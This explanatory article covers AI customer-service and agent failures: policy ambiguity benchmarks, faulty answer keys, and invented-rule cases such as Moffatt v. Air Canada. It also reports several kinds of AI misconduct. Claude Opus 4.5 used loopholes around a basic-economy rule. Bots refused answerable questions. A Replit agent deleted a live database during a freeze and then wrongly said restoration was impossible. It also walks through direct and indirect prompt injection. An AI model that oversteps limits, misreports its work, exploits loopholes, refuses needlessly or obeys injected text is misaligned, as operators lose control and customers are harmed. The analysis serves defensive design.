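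The researchers paired each request with ten customer personas, which set the simulated customer's personality, way of speaking and background. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, and the open models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B handled all 400 scenarios. The seven possible outcomes were a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, escalation to an employee, or the customer giving up.

All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and they reached four different outcomes in 13.3%. That agreement rate is low, even for a test as strict as agreement among four models. If each model had picked outcomes at random, at their overall frequencies, all four would have agreed about 1.5% of the time.

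Each model also produced different outcomes when given the same scenario again. The researchers ran 98 of the scenarios three times with each model and compared the runs in pairs. Two runs had the same outcome 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1, 46.7% for Qwen, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. At GPT-5's rate, a customer who requested the same return twice would get a different outcome about two times in three.

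These percentages compare two runs at a time, while the much lower 4.2% compares four, so it is fairer to compare them with the agreement between pairs of different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed on 21.1% of the scenarios. GPT-4.1 and Qwen agreed on 41.7%, which is more often than two runs of GPT-5 agreed with each other.

The choice of tasks explains part of this disagreement. The researchers had a model resolve 60 candidate tasks three times each, then chose 40 for the benchmark. These included all 35 tasks whose outcome varied between runs and only five whose outcome stayed the same. The results therefore describe unusually contentious returns. The simulated customer also phrased things differently from run to run, which could have changed some outcomes.

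In a smaller experiment that is closer to the booking assistant, Borkakoty and colleagues took the 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, replaced the policy with one based on Ryanair's real rules, and gave each task two personas, making 100 scenarios. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different outcomes in 47% of them. Over three runs, GPT-4.1's outcome varied in 16 scenarios and GPT-5's in 46. GPT-5's count fell to 23 when the researchers merged outcome labels with nearly the same meaning, so some of the disagreement between the two models may also come from similar labels.

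### Personality and tone

The customer's personality had a small effect. Outcomes favored the customer over the company slightly more when the persona was extraverted (a correlation of 0.08) or neurotic (0.11), and slightly less when it was agreeable (−0.05). Even the strongest correlation explains only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. Borkakoty and colleagues report all three as statistically significant, but they used only ten personas, so one or two unusual ones could have produced the pattern.

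The assistant's persona mattered more. The researchers wrote five personas, ranging from "direct" to "very helpful". With every model, the direct persona refused the most returns and the very helpful one refused the fewest. This partly follows from the setup, because the description of the very helpful persona allowed it to bend small rules. But an operator might write "always put the customer first" only to set a friendly tone. If the policy leaves room for judgment, that line could also change how many refunds the assistant gives.

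### Human judges and clearer rules

People also disagreed about these cases. Annotators read ten of the tasks along with the policy and marked every outcome an employee might plausibly choose. The tasks had an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes each, and the annotators disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of the ten.

Annotators also scored finished conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as policy adherence. Two annotators gave the same score only 23% of the time, and on most qualities their agreement was no better than chance. Their scores were within one point 72% of the time, but two people choosing scores at random would be that close about half the time.

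The weak agreement doesn't affect the 4.2% figure, which comes from outcomes that the models recorded. It does matter for an experiment that tested whether clearer rules help. The researchers gave the models a definite rule for each ambiguity in 80 scenarios, and the average policy adherence score, as judged by GPT-5.4, rose by 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Average scores varied much less than that between repeated runs, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small and depends on a kind of score that people agreed on only weakly.

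Clarifying the policy improved every type of score on average, while adding a separate block of binding rules to the prompt did less well. Borkakoty and colleagues think the binding rules forced some models into outcomes that contradicted their reasoning. They don't report whether clearer rules made the models agree more often, which is what an operator would most want to know.

### A loophole that helped the customer

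A policy can be clearly worded and still permit something the operator wanted to prevent. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Grace, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy during an airline task in τ²-bench. The model failed the test, but they thought it had found a better solution for the customer.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing, gives the details. The policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and under the answer key, the assistant should refuse them. The model found two ways around this. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In other runs, it upgraded the customer, because even basic economy customers may change cabin, and then changed the flight, which the policy allows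 in the higher cabin. In some cases it could then move the customer back down.

Anthropic thinks empathy drove this behavior. When a simulated customer needed to travel at a different time after a death in the family, the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning. That shows what the model was responding to, but it is weak evidence of why the model chose the loophole.

An airline can sell basic economy cheaply because those customers give up the right to switch flights. If an assistant upgrades a customer, changes the flight and then downgrades them again, that customer gets flexibility that others paid for, so the workaround can easily be seen as a failure. An experienced employee would understand the purpose of the rule and might bend it only for a grieving customer. An assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day could turn the same exception into normal practice within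 a week.

On the other hand, the assistant kept to the wording of the rules and got the customer what they needed. The airline chose to allow cabin changes, and the customer pays the difference in price. If the airline intended something it never wrote down, it can't fairly expect the assistant to put that intention above a customer's right under the written policy. A customer who later learned of a permitted way to change the flight would be justifiably annoyed that the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

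Even the literal reading is open to dispute. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints τ-bench's airline policy, which forbids the assistant from providing procedures that did not come from the user or the tools. Suggesting a workaround might break that rule. But read just as literally, the rule would also stop the assistant from explaining the airline's cancellation procedure, which comes from the policy itself.

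Whether a workaround is acceptable probably depends on how it is done. A customer who upgrades and stays in the higher cabin has paid the airline's price for flexibility, so the rule still serves its purpose. Cancelling and rebooking, as the assistant did for Mia, also seems fine if the policy lets every customer cancel. Upgrading a customer and then downgrading them is much harder to defend, because it leaves them with a basic economy ticket that they have, in effect, changed.

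The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic told it explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a change. This suggests the model could follow the policy's intention once somebody had written it down. However, operators can close a loophole this way only if they have thought of it or seen the assistant use it.

The loopholes also affected the model's score. After Anthropic corrected the airline test for these and other faults, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. The gap between them grew from 0.1 to 10.4 points. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline test to measure policy adherence. It has an interest in saying so, but other researchers had also found serious problems with the answer keys.

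### When the answer key is wrong

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench by hand. They corrected the answer keys for 24 tasks and judged that the instructions to the simulated customer had too little detail in 31.

With two of the faulty keys, the assistant could pass only by breaking the policy. The airline may give compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. In both tasks the customer did neither, but the keys required certificates worth $150 and $50.

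Five other keys accepted only one result or sequence of actions where several were valid. Another five placed cancellations or upgrades too early, for example before the customer had chosen which booking to cancel. Errors in the rest included wrong passenger names and charges for bags that should have been free.

The corrections changed which model looked best:

| Airline success rate | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
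|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first when the tasks were corrected. An airline that chose a model by the original scores would have rejected it.

Faulty keys also distort measurements of how well a model's confidence matches its results. A model that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks, the match improved for most models.

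An answer key can also be correct and still reward the wrong behavior. In many of τ-bench's airline tasks, the assistant should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the same tasks in Yao and colleagues' experiment with the policy in its prompt.

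The corrections also depend on how people interpret the policy, and specialists disagree. In Cuadron and colleagues' version, one task treats canceling and rebooking as the proper way to change a basic economy ticket, and another treats upgrading to economy first as the proper way. Anthropic calls both routes loopholes.

Another correction is even more debatable. A customer claims that somebody at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original answer key, the correct action was only to look up the booking, but the corrected key has the assistant cancel it. If an airline accepted such claims without checking them, any customer could get a cancellation by lying.

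Audits differ from *SABER* in how many tasks they count as faulty. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) also reports scores without faulty airline tasks, and its percentages are consistent with 16 tasks with wrong keys and three with faulty instructions. Removing those tasks raised GPT-4o's success rate from 42.4% to 60.0%. But it succeeded in all five attempts on only 32.3% of the remaining tasks, so faulty tasks don't fully explain its inconsistency.

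### Can an assistant break an ambiguous rule?

If reasonable people can read a rule in several ways, the assistant can sometimes act on any of those readings without violating it. For example, an airline that promises refunds for "serious illness" can't fairly blame the assistant for either refunding or refusing a customer with a migraine.

But even a vague rule excludes some behavior. A run breaks the rule if it fails under every reasonable reading, and complies if it passes under all of them. Only runs that pass under some readings and fail under others are open to dispute. In DRIP-R, the annotators found about four of the seven outcomes plausible for a typical task, so the other three or so would still be mistakes. Sending the migraine refund to a stranger's card is wrong whatever "serious" means.

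The operator can also set requirements for the disputed cases, such as giving customers in the same circumstances the same outcome. A single conversation can't show whether the assistant is consistent, so a tester has to run the same case several times and compare the outcomes. GPT-5 would have failed this test in most of DRIP-R's repeated scenarios. Consistency isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that refuses every claim would also pass.

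The airline could deal with that problem by telling the assistant to default to the interpretation that favors the customer for refunds of up to $100. Refusing an $80 migraine claim would then be a clear violation, even though nobody has defined "serious". Some customers would learn to describe every headache as a migraine, but the limit caps the airline's loss on each claim.

For larger amounts, the airline could require the assistant to escalate the conversation to an employee. τ-bench's policy mostly prevents this, because the assistant must transfer a customer if and only if it can't handle the request within the scope of its actions. The assistant can issue a refund even when the rule is vague, so it has to guess instead of asking for help.

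Escalation takes staff time. If unclear rules affect 2% of 10,000 daily conversations and an employee spends six minutes on each affected conversation, the airline needs about three employees to do the 20 hours of work a day. It could reduce this work by adding the employees' decisions to the policy, so that they don't have to answer the same question again.

The main weakness of a default reading or an escalation rule is that the assistant has to notice that a rule is unclear. Models often miss ambiguity in customers' requests, and they may miss it in policies too. An operator can find some of the unclear rules in advance. Anthropic's guide recommends writing test tasks so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Similarly, an airline could give two employees the same hundred awkward cases and see where they disagree. It could then settle most of those questions in the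 policy and list the remaining topics, such as refunds after a bereavement, as ones the assistant always passes to an employee. The assistant would only have to recognize the topic, which is easier than recognizing that a rule has two meanings.

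## Answers and promises outside the company's policy

When customers ask about something that no rule in the assistant's context covers, the assistant may make up a rule. The airline's policy forbids this, but the software doesn't prevent it.

### How a bot comes to state a rule that doesn't exist

Suppose a customer writes, "My grandmother died and I had to fly at short notice. Can I get some of the fare back?" An airline's full rules are usually too long to include in every context, so the harness uses retrieval: it searches a collection of documents and adds the few passages that best match the question. Retrieval fails if nobody wrote the rule down or the page is missing from the collection. The search can also pick the wrong page, for example because the customer wrote "grandmother died" and the airline's page uses the word "bereavement".

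The model then has to write a reply without the rule. The text about refunds that it learned from usually mentions a form and a deadline, so "Send us the form within 90 days" is a likely continuation, whether or not this airline has such a rule. The model could also reply that it doesn't know, but nothing in the context shows that a passage is missing. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this kind of error confabulation, in which the system fills a gap with something that sounds right and states it as confidently as a real policy.

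The customer sees the invented rule in the airline's own chat window, in the same tone as the earlier correct answers. An employee who was guessing might say "I think" or offer to check.

Accurate documents don't always prevent this. Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the company's two managing directors, Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot answered yes. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither director had a specialist qualification, and the last two specialist titles don't exist.

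The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. According to the judgment, the website had never described the directors as specialists. However, the website had advertised that some of the company's other doctors held specialist titles. The bot may have transferred those titles to the directors, especially as all three questions contained the word "specialist", but the judgment doesn't establish the cause.

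### One gap, many customers

A bot uses the same model, instructions and documents for every customer, so a gap in them can affect anyone who asks about it, whereas an employee who misremembers a rule misinforms only the customers they serve. Say 50 of the airline's 10,000 daily customers ask about bereavement refunds, and the assistant gives 30 of them a made-up rule. If the airline takes 90 days to notice, 2,700 people will have received a false answer. The model may give some of them a deadline of 30 days and others 90.

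The airline will notice an invented rule sooner if it is too generous, because customers will claim the refund and complain when they don't get it. If the assistant wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund, many will believe it and won't complain. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often the assistant invents rules.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal decision about a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a small claim over a bereavement fare. The facts below come from that decision, and amounts are in Canadian dollars.

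Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada had written that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

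Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on November 17, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

The decision doesn't establish that a language model made up the 90-day policy, though PYMNTS calls it "fabricated". Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. An employee could have typed the reply into a rule-based bot years earlier, so the case is important legally but is poor evidence of how language models behave.

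Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things, each on the balance of probabilities:

- **Air Canada owed them a duty of care.** Rivers found that it did, because it was a company providing a service to a consumer.
- **The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.** The chatbot's reply conflicted with the linked page.
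- **Air Canada made the statement negligently.** Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
- **Moffatt reasonably relied on it.** Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- **The reliance caused a loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare.

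Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it didn't explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his description of what the airline's argument implied, though news reports often present them as the airline's own. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there.

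The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its tariff, its contract with passengers, but didn't provide the relevant text, so Rivers found that it had not proven a defense under the contract.

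He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02. (The decision's itemized prices give damages of $670.88, because two of its sums are off by $10 each.) Moffatt therefore received roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

The decision has limited authority. As Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision and doesn't bind courts in other countries. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, points out that the airline apparently didn't rely on any website terms that disclaimed liability, so the decision doesn't settle how a clear warning would have affected the outcome. Rivers also didn't hold that a chatbot's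 statement becomes part of the contract. He compensated Moffatt for a loss, so a customer who had read the same reply but never bought a ticket would have had nothing to claim.

### An invented rule, a misstated law and a one-dollar car

In April 2025, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, began logging some users out when they switched devices. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor was designed "to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such rule. The user's post about the email spread through online forums, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations.

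Co-founder Michael Truell apologized and told users they could use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labeling AI-written support emails. A bug that affected slow connections seems to have caused the logouts. Cursor may not have had a document explaining the problem when the user first wrote in, in which case better retrieval would not have helped. The bot should have replied that it didn't know the cause and passed the question to an employee.

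New York City's chatbot gave wrong answers about laws that the city had already published. The city launched it in 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. When journalists tested it the next year, it told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All of this was illegal. Quartz asked the housing question again and got the correct answer, so a single test could have missed the problem. The bot cited the city's payroll information for its wrong answer about tips, so a link to an official source doesn't guarantee that the answer agrees with it.

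The city kept the bot online but warned users not to treat its answers as legal advice, corrected some of them, and apparently limited the questions it would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable", and by February 4 the city had taken it down. An airline can honor a refund that its bot invented, but a city can't let an employer keep workers' tips because a chatbot approved it, so this kind of error is harder to put right than Air Canada's.

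In the third case, a user deliberately made the bot fail. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, in 2023 to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. The bot then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar.

The dealer didn't sell the car at that price. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, shut it down on the dealer's website. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider (*A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site*, 2023) that people had tried for hours to make the bot misbehave and that most attempts had failed. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused. Horwitz also said, correctly, that normal shoppers don't behave this way, but people who do can keep trying. If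 each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Business Insider describes the one-dollar offer as not legally binding, although no court considered it. Bakke had dictated the words himself and could hardly claim that he believed them. A later case was much less clear, because the customer, Zack Giacomelli, had used no tricks and had no reason to doubt the offer he received. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him, offering to buy back his car for $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. A sales representative then told him that Quinn was a chatbot that had made a mistake, and offered $20,000. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, the dealer honored the first offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. A sales manager said an employee's miscommunication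 had led the bot to treat the loan balance as the dealer's price.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Suppose the booking assistant promises a customer a refund that the policy doesn't allow, and the customer buys a ticket because of it. A legal analysis published by Mondaq explains why the airline may still be liable even if it never authorized the assistant to change its terms. The lack of authority may mean that the promise didn't change the contract, but the customer could still claim misrepresentation or argue that the airline made the assistant appear to have authority. It also matters whether the customer's reliance was reasonable, and Moffatt's claim differs from Bakke's on this point.

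A company can also get into legal trouble even when its bot says nothing false. Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who writes, "That transfer was not mine." Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank must follow a set procedure when it receives a notice of an error that meets certain conditions. If the message counts as such a notice and the bot replies politely but doesn't pass it on, the bank could break the rule.

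In the most important recent ruling, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify in May 2026 to stop describing its directors, Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach. The company argued that its bot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. The court held that the bot was a tool the company used to communicate with customers, and that the company had enough control over it, noting how easily it had stopped the false answers after the consumer association complained.

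The Hamm ruling is stricter than *Moffatt* in one respect. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care, so evidence of thorough testing might have helped it. The Hamm court applied German unfair-competition law, and under its reasoning even correct programming and accurate training data do not rule out liability, as Marian Klingebiel of UNVERZAGT Law reports in *Liability for AI* (2026). The consumer association also didn't need to find a customer who had lost money. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

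DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. That prediction seems reasonable, but two rulings from different legal systems are little evidence for it. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, for example, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha say they know of no reported South African case on the question.

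Disclaimers probably help less than companies hope. Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one fact in deciding whether a customer reasonably relied on the bot. A general warning may count for little if the bot sits inside a customer's account, addresses them by name and gives them a specific deadline. Aesthetify argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would check a doctor's profile on the website, but it lost on every point. Bastian (2026) reports that another German court rejected a similar argument from Google about false claims in its AI search summaries. In England, statute limits how far a business can exclude its liability, according to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026). The bot also saves customers little time if they must check every answer elsewhere.

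Regulators have taken a similar position. Australia's consumer regulator warned in 2025 that companies may face penalties when AI-generated answers mislead consumers, according to Inside Retail. Such answers could include telling a shopper that they have no right to a refund when they do. PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 report. Neither warning shows how a regulator would treat a company whose bot gave a wrong answer despite careful testing.

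### A bot that refuses too much

An obvious response to these problems is to make the bot answer less. About a day after the one-dollar offer spread online, The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access to ChatGPT* found that Fullpath's bots refused anything unrelated to cars. A car dealer loses almost nothing from that restriction. Aesthetify took a cruder approach, telling its bot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist and filtering the word out of replies. The bot can no longer falsely give the directors that title, but it also can't confirm that another doctor at the company holds it.

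In 2025, New York City's technology office reviewed 48 questions that the city's chatbot should have answered. The chatbot had not answered 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The audit doesn't explain how the office chose the questions, so 48% is not a reliable estimate of the overall rate of unanswered questions.

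The auditors also tested the bot. When they asked about trash disposal for businesses, it replied that it only knew about New York City government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, while one about a "5 year old kid" worked. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors warned that such sensitivity to wording could particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. They didn't establish whether the refusals came from the city's restrictions or from a fault such as poor retrieval.

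Refusals can also be left out of a company's statistics. The city claimed the bot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the city had counted recorded prompts instead of the questions people asked. With all questions included, they put accuracy for August 2025 at 84.8% to 92.7%. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 rated it negatively. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, but the city erred in the other direction by counting everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

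Unnecessary refusals are expensive if customers then ask for an employee. If the booking assistant refused 10% of its 10,000 daily conversations without good reason and each one took an employee six minutes, the airline would need 100 extra hours of work a day, or about 15 employees. Without them, customers would be stuck with a bot that won't help. From January 1, 2027, businesses in California must try to connect such customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

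How cautious the assistant should be depends on what a wrong answer would cost. The rule for when to ask a customer a question also works for when to escalate to an employee, with the cost of the employee's time replacing the cost of asking. Suppose six minutes of an employee's time costs $5. If a false answer about bereavement refunds costs $650, about what it cost in *Moffatt*, the assistant should escalate whenever the chance of error is above 0.8%. If a wrong answer about baggage sizes costs $20, the assistant can answer unless the chance of error is above 25%.

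A single instruction such as "if in doubt, refuse" ignores this difference. It also relies on the model to detect when its answer is uncertain, which Sam and the New York bot failed to do. The airline can instead set a rule for each topic. It could let the model answer baggage questions freely, use a fixed, approved reply for bereavement fares, and send disputed refunds to an employee. Customers would get fewer improvised answers on the subjects where a false one costs them the most, and they could still ask about everything else in their own words.

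## Actions outside the task, and text written to cause them

When the assistant makes a false promise, the airline usually has time to correct it before paying anything. When the assistant calls a tool, the money moves or the booking changes at once. How much damage such a call can do depends on the tools and credentials the operator has given the feature, whatever the prompt says. (Credentials are the account or key that the harness uses to log in to the airline's systems.)

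### What a refund tool makes possible

Suppose the airline's refund tool accepts any booking number and any amount, and always pays the card that bought the ticket. The system prompt tells the assistant to refund only the customer in the conversation and never more than the fare. The tool still permits all of the following:

| | Any booking number | Any amount |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | The model gets one digit wrong and refunds a stranger. | The model refunds $4,250 instead of $425. |
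| A curious user | A customer types a friend's booking number to see what happens, and the friend gets a refund. | A customer asks for $50 extra because the wait was so long, and gets it. |
| A fraudulent user | A customer gets refunds for friends whose tickets are not refundable. | A customer buys a $90 ticket and talks the assistant into refunding $9,000. |

The prompt only makes the six outcomes less likely, but changing the tool can rule them out. If the harness takes the booking number from the customer's login, the outcomes in the first column can't happen. If the tool calculates the amount from the fare paid, those in the second column can't happen either. The assistant could still refund a customer who has no right to a refund, but each such mistake would cost the airline at most one fare.

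Tools that only read data can also do harm. For example, a lookup tool that accepts any booking number can show a user a stranger's travel plans.

Credentials matter most when a tool is general. The refund tool can only make refunds, even if the account it uses is also allowed to delete bookings. But many coding agents can run any command they write, so the account's permissions may be the only limit on what they can do.

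### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

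The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The airline's assistant has the same problem. If a customer asks for a refund using a stranger's booking number, the booking system receives the request from the airline's account, which is allowed to refund any booking. Nothing in the request shows that it came from a customer who isn't allowed to refund that booking.

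Hardy argues against fixing this by having the compiler reject the billing file's name, because other files were also sensitive and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities.

He prefers capabilities. A capability identifies a particular thing and carries permission to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not have given it one for the billing file because they had no such capability themselves. For the airline, logging in would give the harness a reference to Mia's booking, and the refund tool would accept only such references instead of a number that anyone can type.

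Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to its directory. An operator can make the same mistake by adding a refund tool to an assistant that has safely answered questions for a year. The model and most of the prompt stay the same, but a customer who manipulates the assistant can now get a payment instead of just a silly reply.

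### How text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from someone entitled to give it. It can turn an assistant into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority on someone else's behalf. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent.

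SQL injection is an older attack on websites, in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the customer's data, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the policy, the customer's messages and the tool results all reach it as one text. Developers can label some of the text as data, which helps, but the label is also text that the model has to interpret.

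In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the conversation. A man used this method to get a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to offer him a car for one dollar.

In indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through something it reads while working for somebody else, such as an email, a hotel review or a note on a booking. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in their CV telling the recruiter's scoring software to approve them. At the airline, a travel agent might be able to write a note on Mia's booking. If she later asks about her baggage allowance, the assistant reads the booking, including the note, and she may lose her ticket if it follows an instruction written there.

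With indirect injection, anyone who can write text the assistant reads can be an attacker. An airline that considers only direct injection will see only its customers as possible attackers. A demo is unlikely to reveal the risk of indirect injection, because the notes on the presenter's test bookings are probably empty or written by colleagues.

### How well models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants. Attackers succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant.

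Even 0.5% is a poor result if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, about 600 would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success against the most resistant model, and about 34 would do so against the least resistant. The participants also didn't seem to run out of ideas, since successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts.

However, the competition was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone writing a note on an airline booking would have to guess both. Real attackers also risk detection while they practice, which is why David C recommends that operators watch for failed tool calls. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit for attacks that have only one turn to work, not an estimate of how often attacks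 happen.

In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking an important email as read while sorting a mailbox. At an airline, the equivalent would be an agent that answers a baggage question politely and accurately, but also makes a booking change that the customer didn't request and isn't told about.

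The models in the competition date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off, so newer products may do better. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### The Replit deletion

An agent can also go outside its task when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language instructions. He had a prototype within hours, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him a few days later calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

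About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Much of this account comes from Lemkin and his company, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Lemkin said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something, but it is unclear what. SaaStr connects these warnings to the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark just after describing a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. News reports also repeat the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when its queries came back empty. The model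 wrote this explanation afterwards, when Lemkin questioned it, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

The deletion was possible because Replit used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr had assumed that development and live data were separate. Lemkin also complained that nothing in Replit could enforce a freeze, and said the agent broke the next one within seconds.

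Repeating an instruction eleven times doesn't provide eleven independent safeguards, because every repetition depends on the same model following it. Long projects also give a model many opportunities to fail. If an agent respects a rule in 99.9% of its actions, and each action is independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 1,000 actions.

Masad wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Replit's main fix was to separate the development database from the live one and restrict the agent to the development database by default, so the safety of the live data no longer depended on the agent obeying an instruction. Replit also gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation, which might have prevented the false statement about restoring the data. It announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent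 without letting it change anything, but SaaStr pointed out that this mode wouldn't enforce a freeze while the agent was working.

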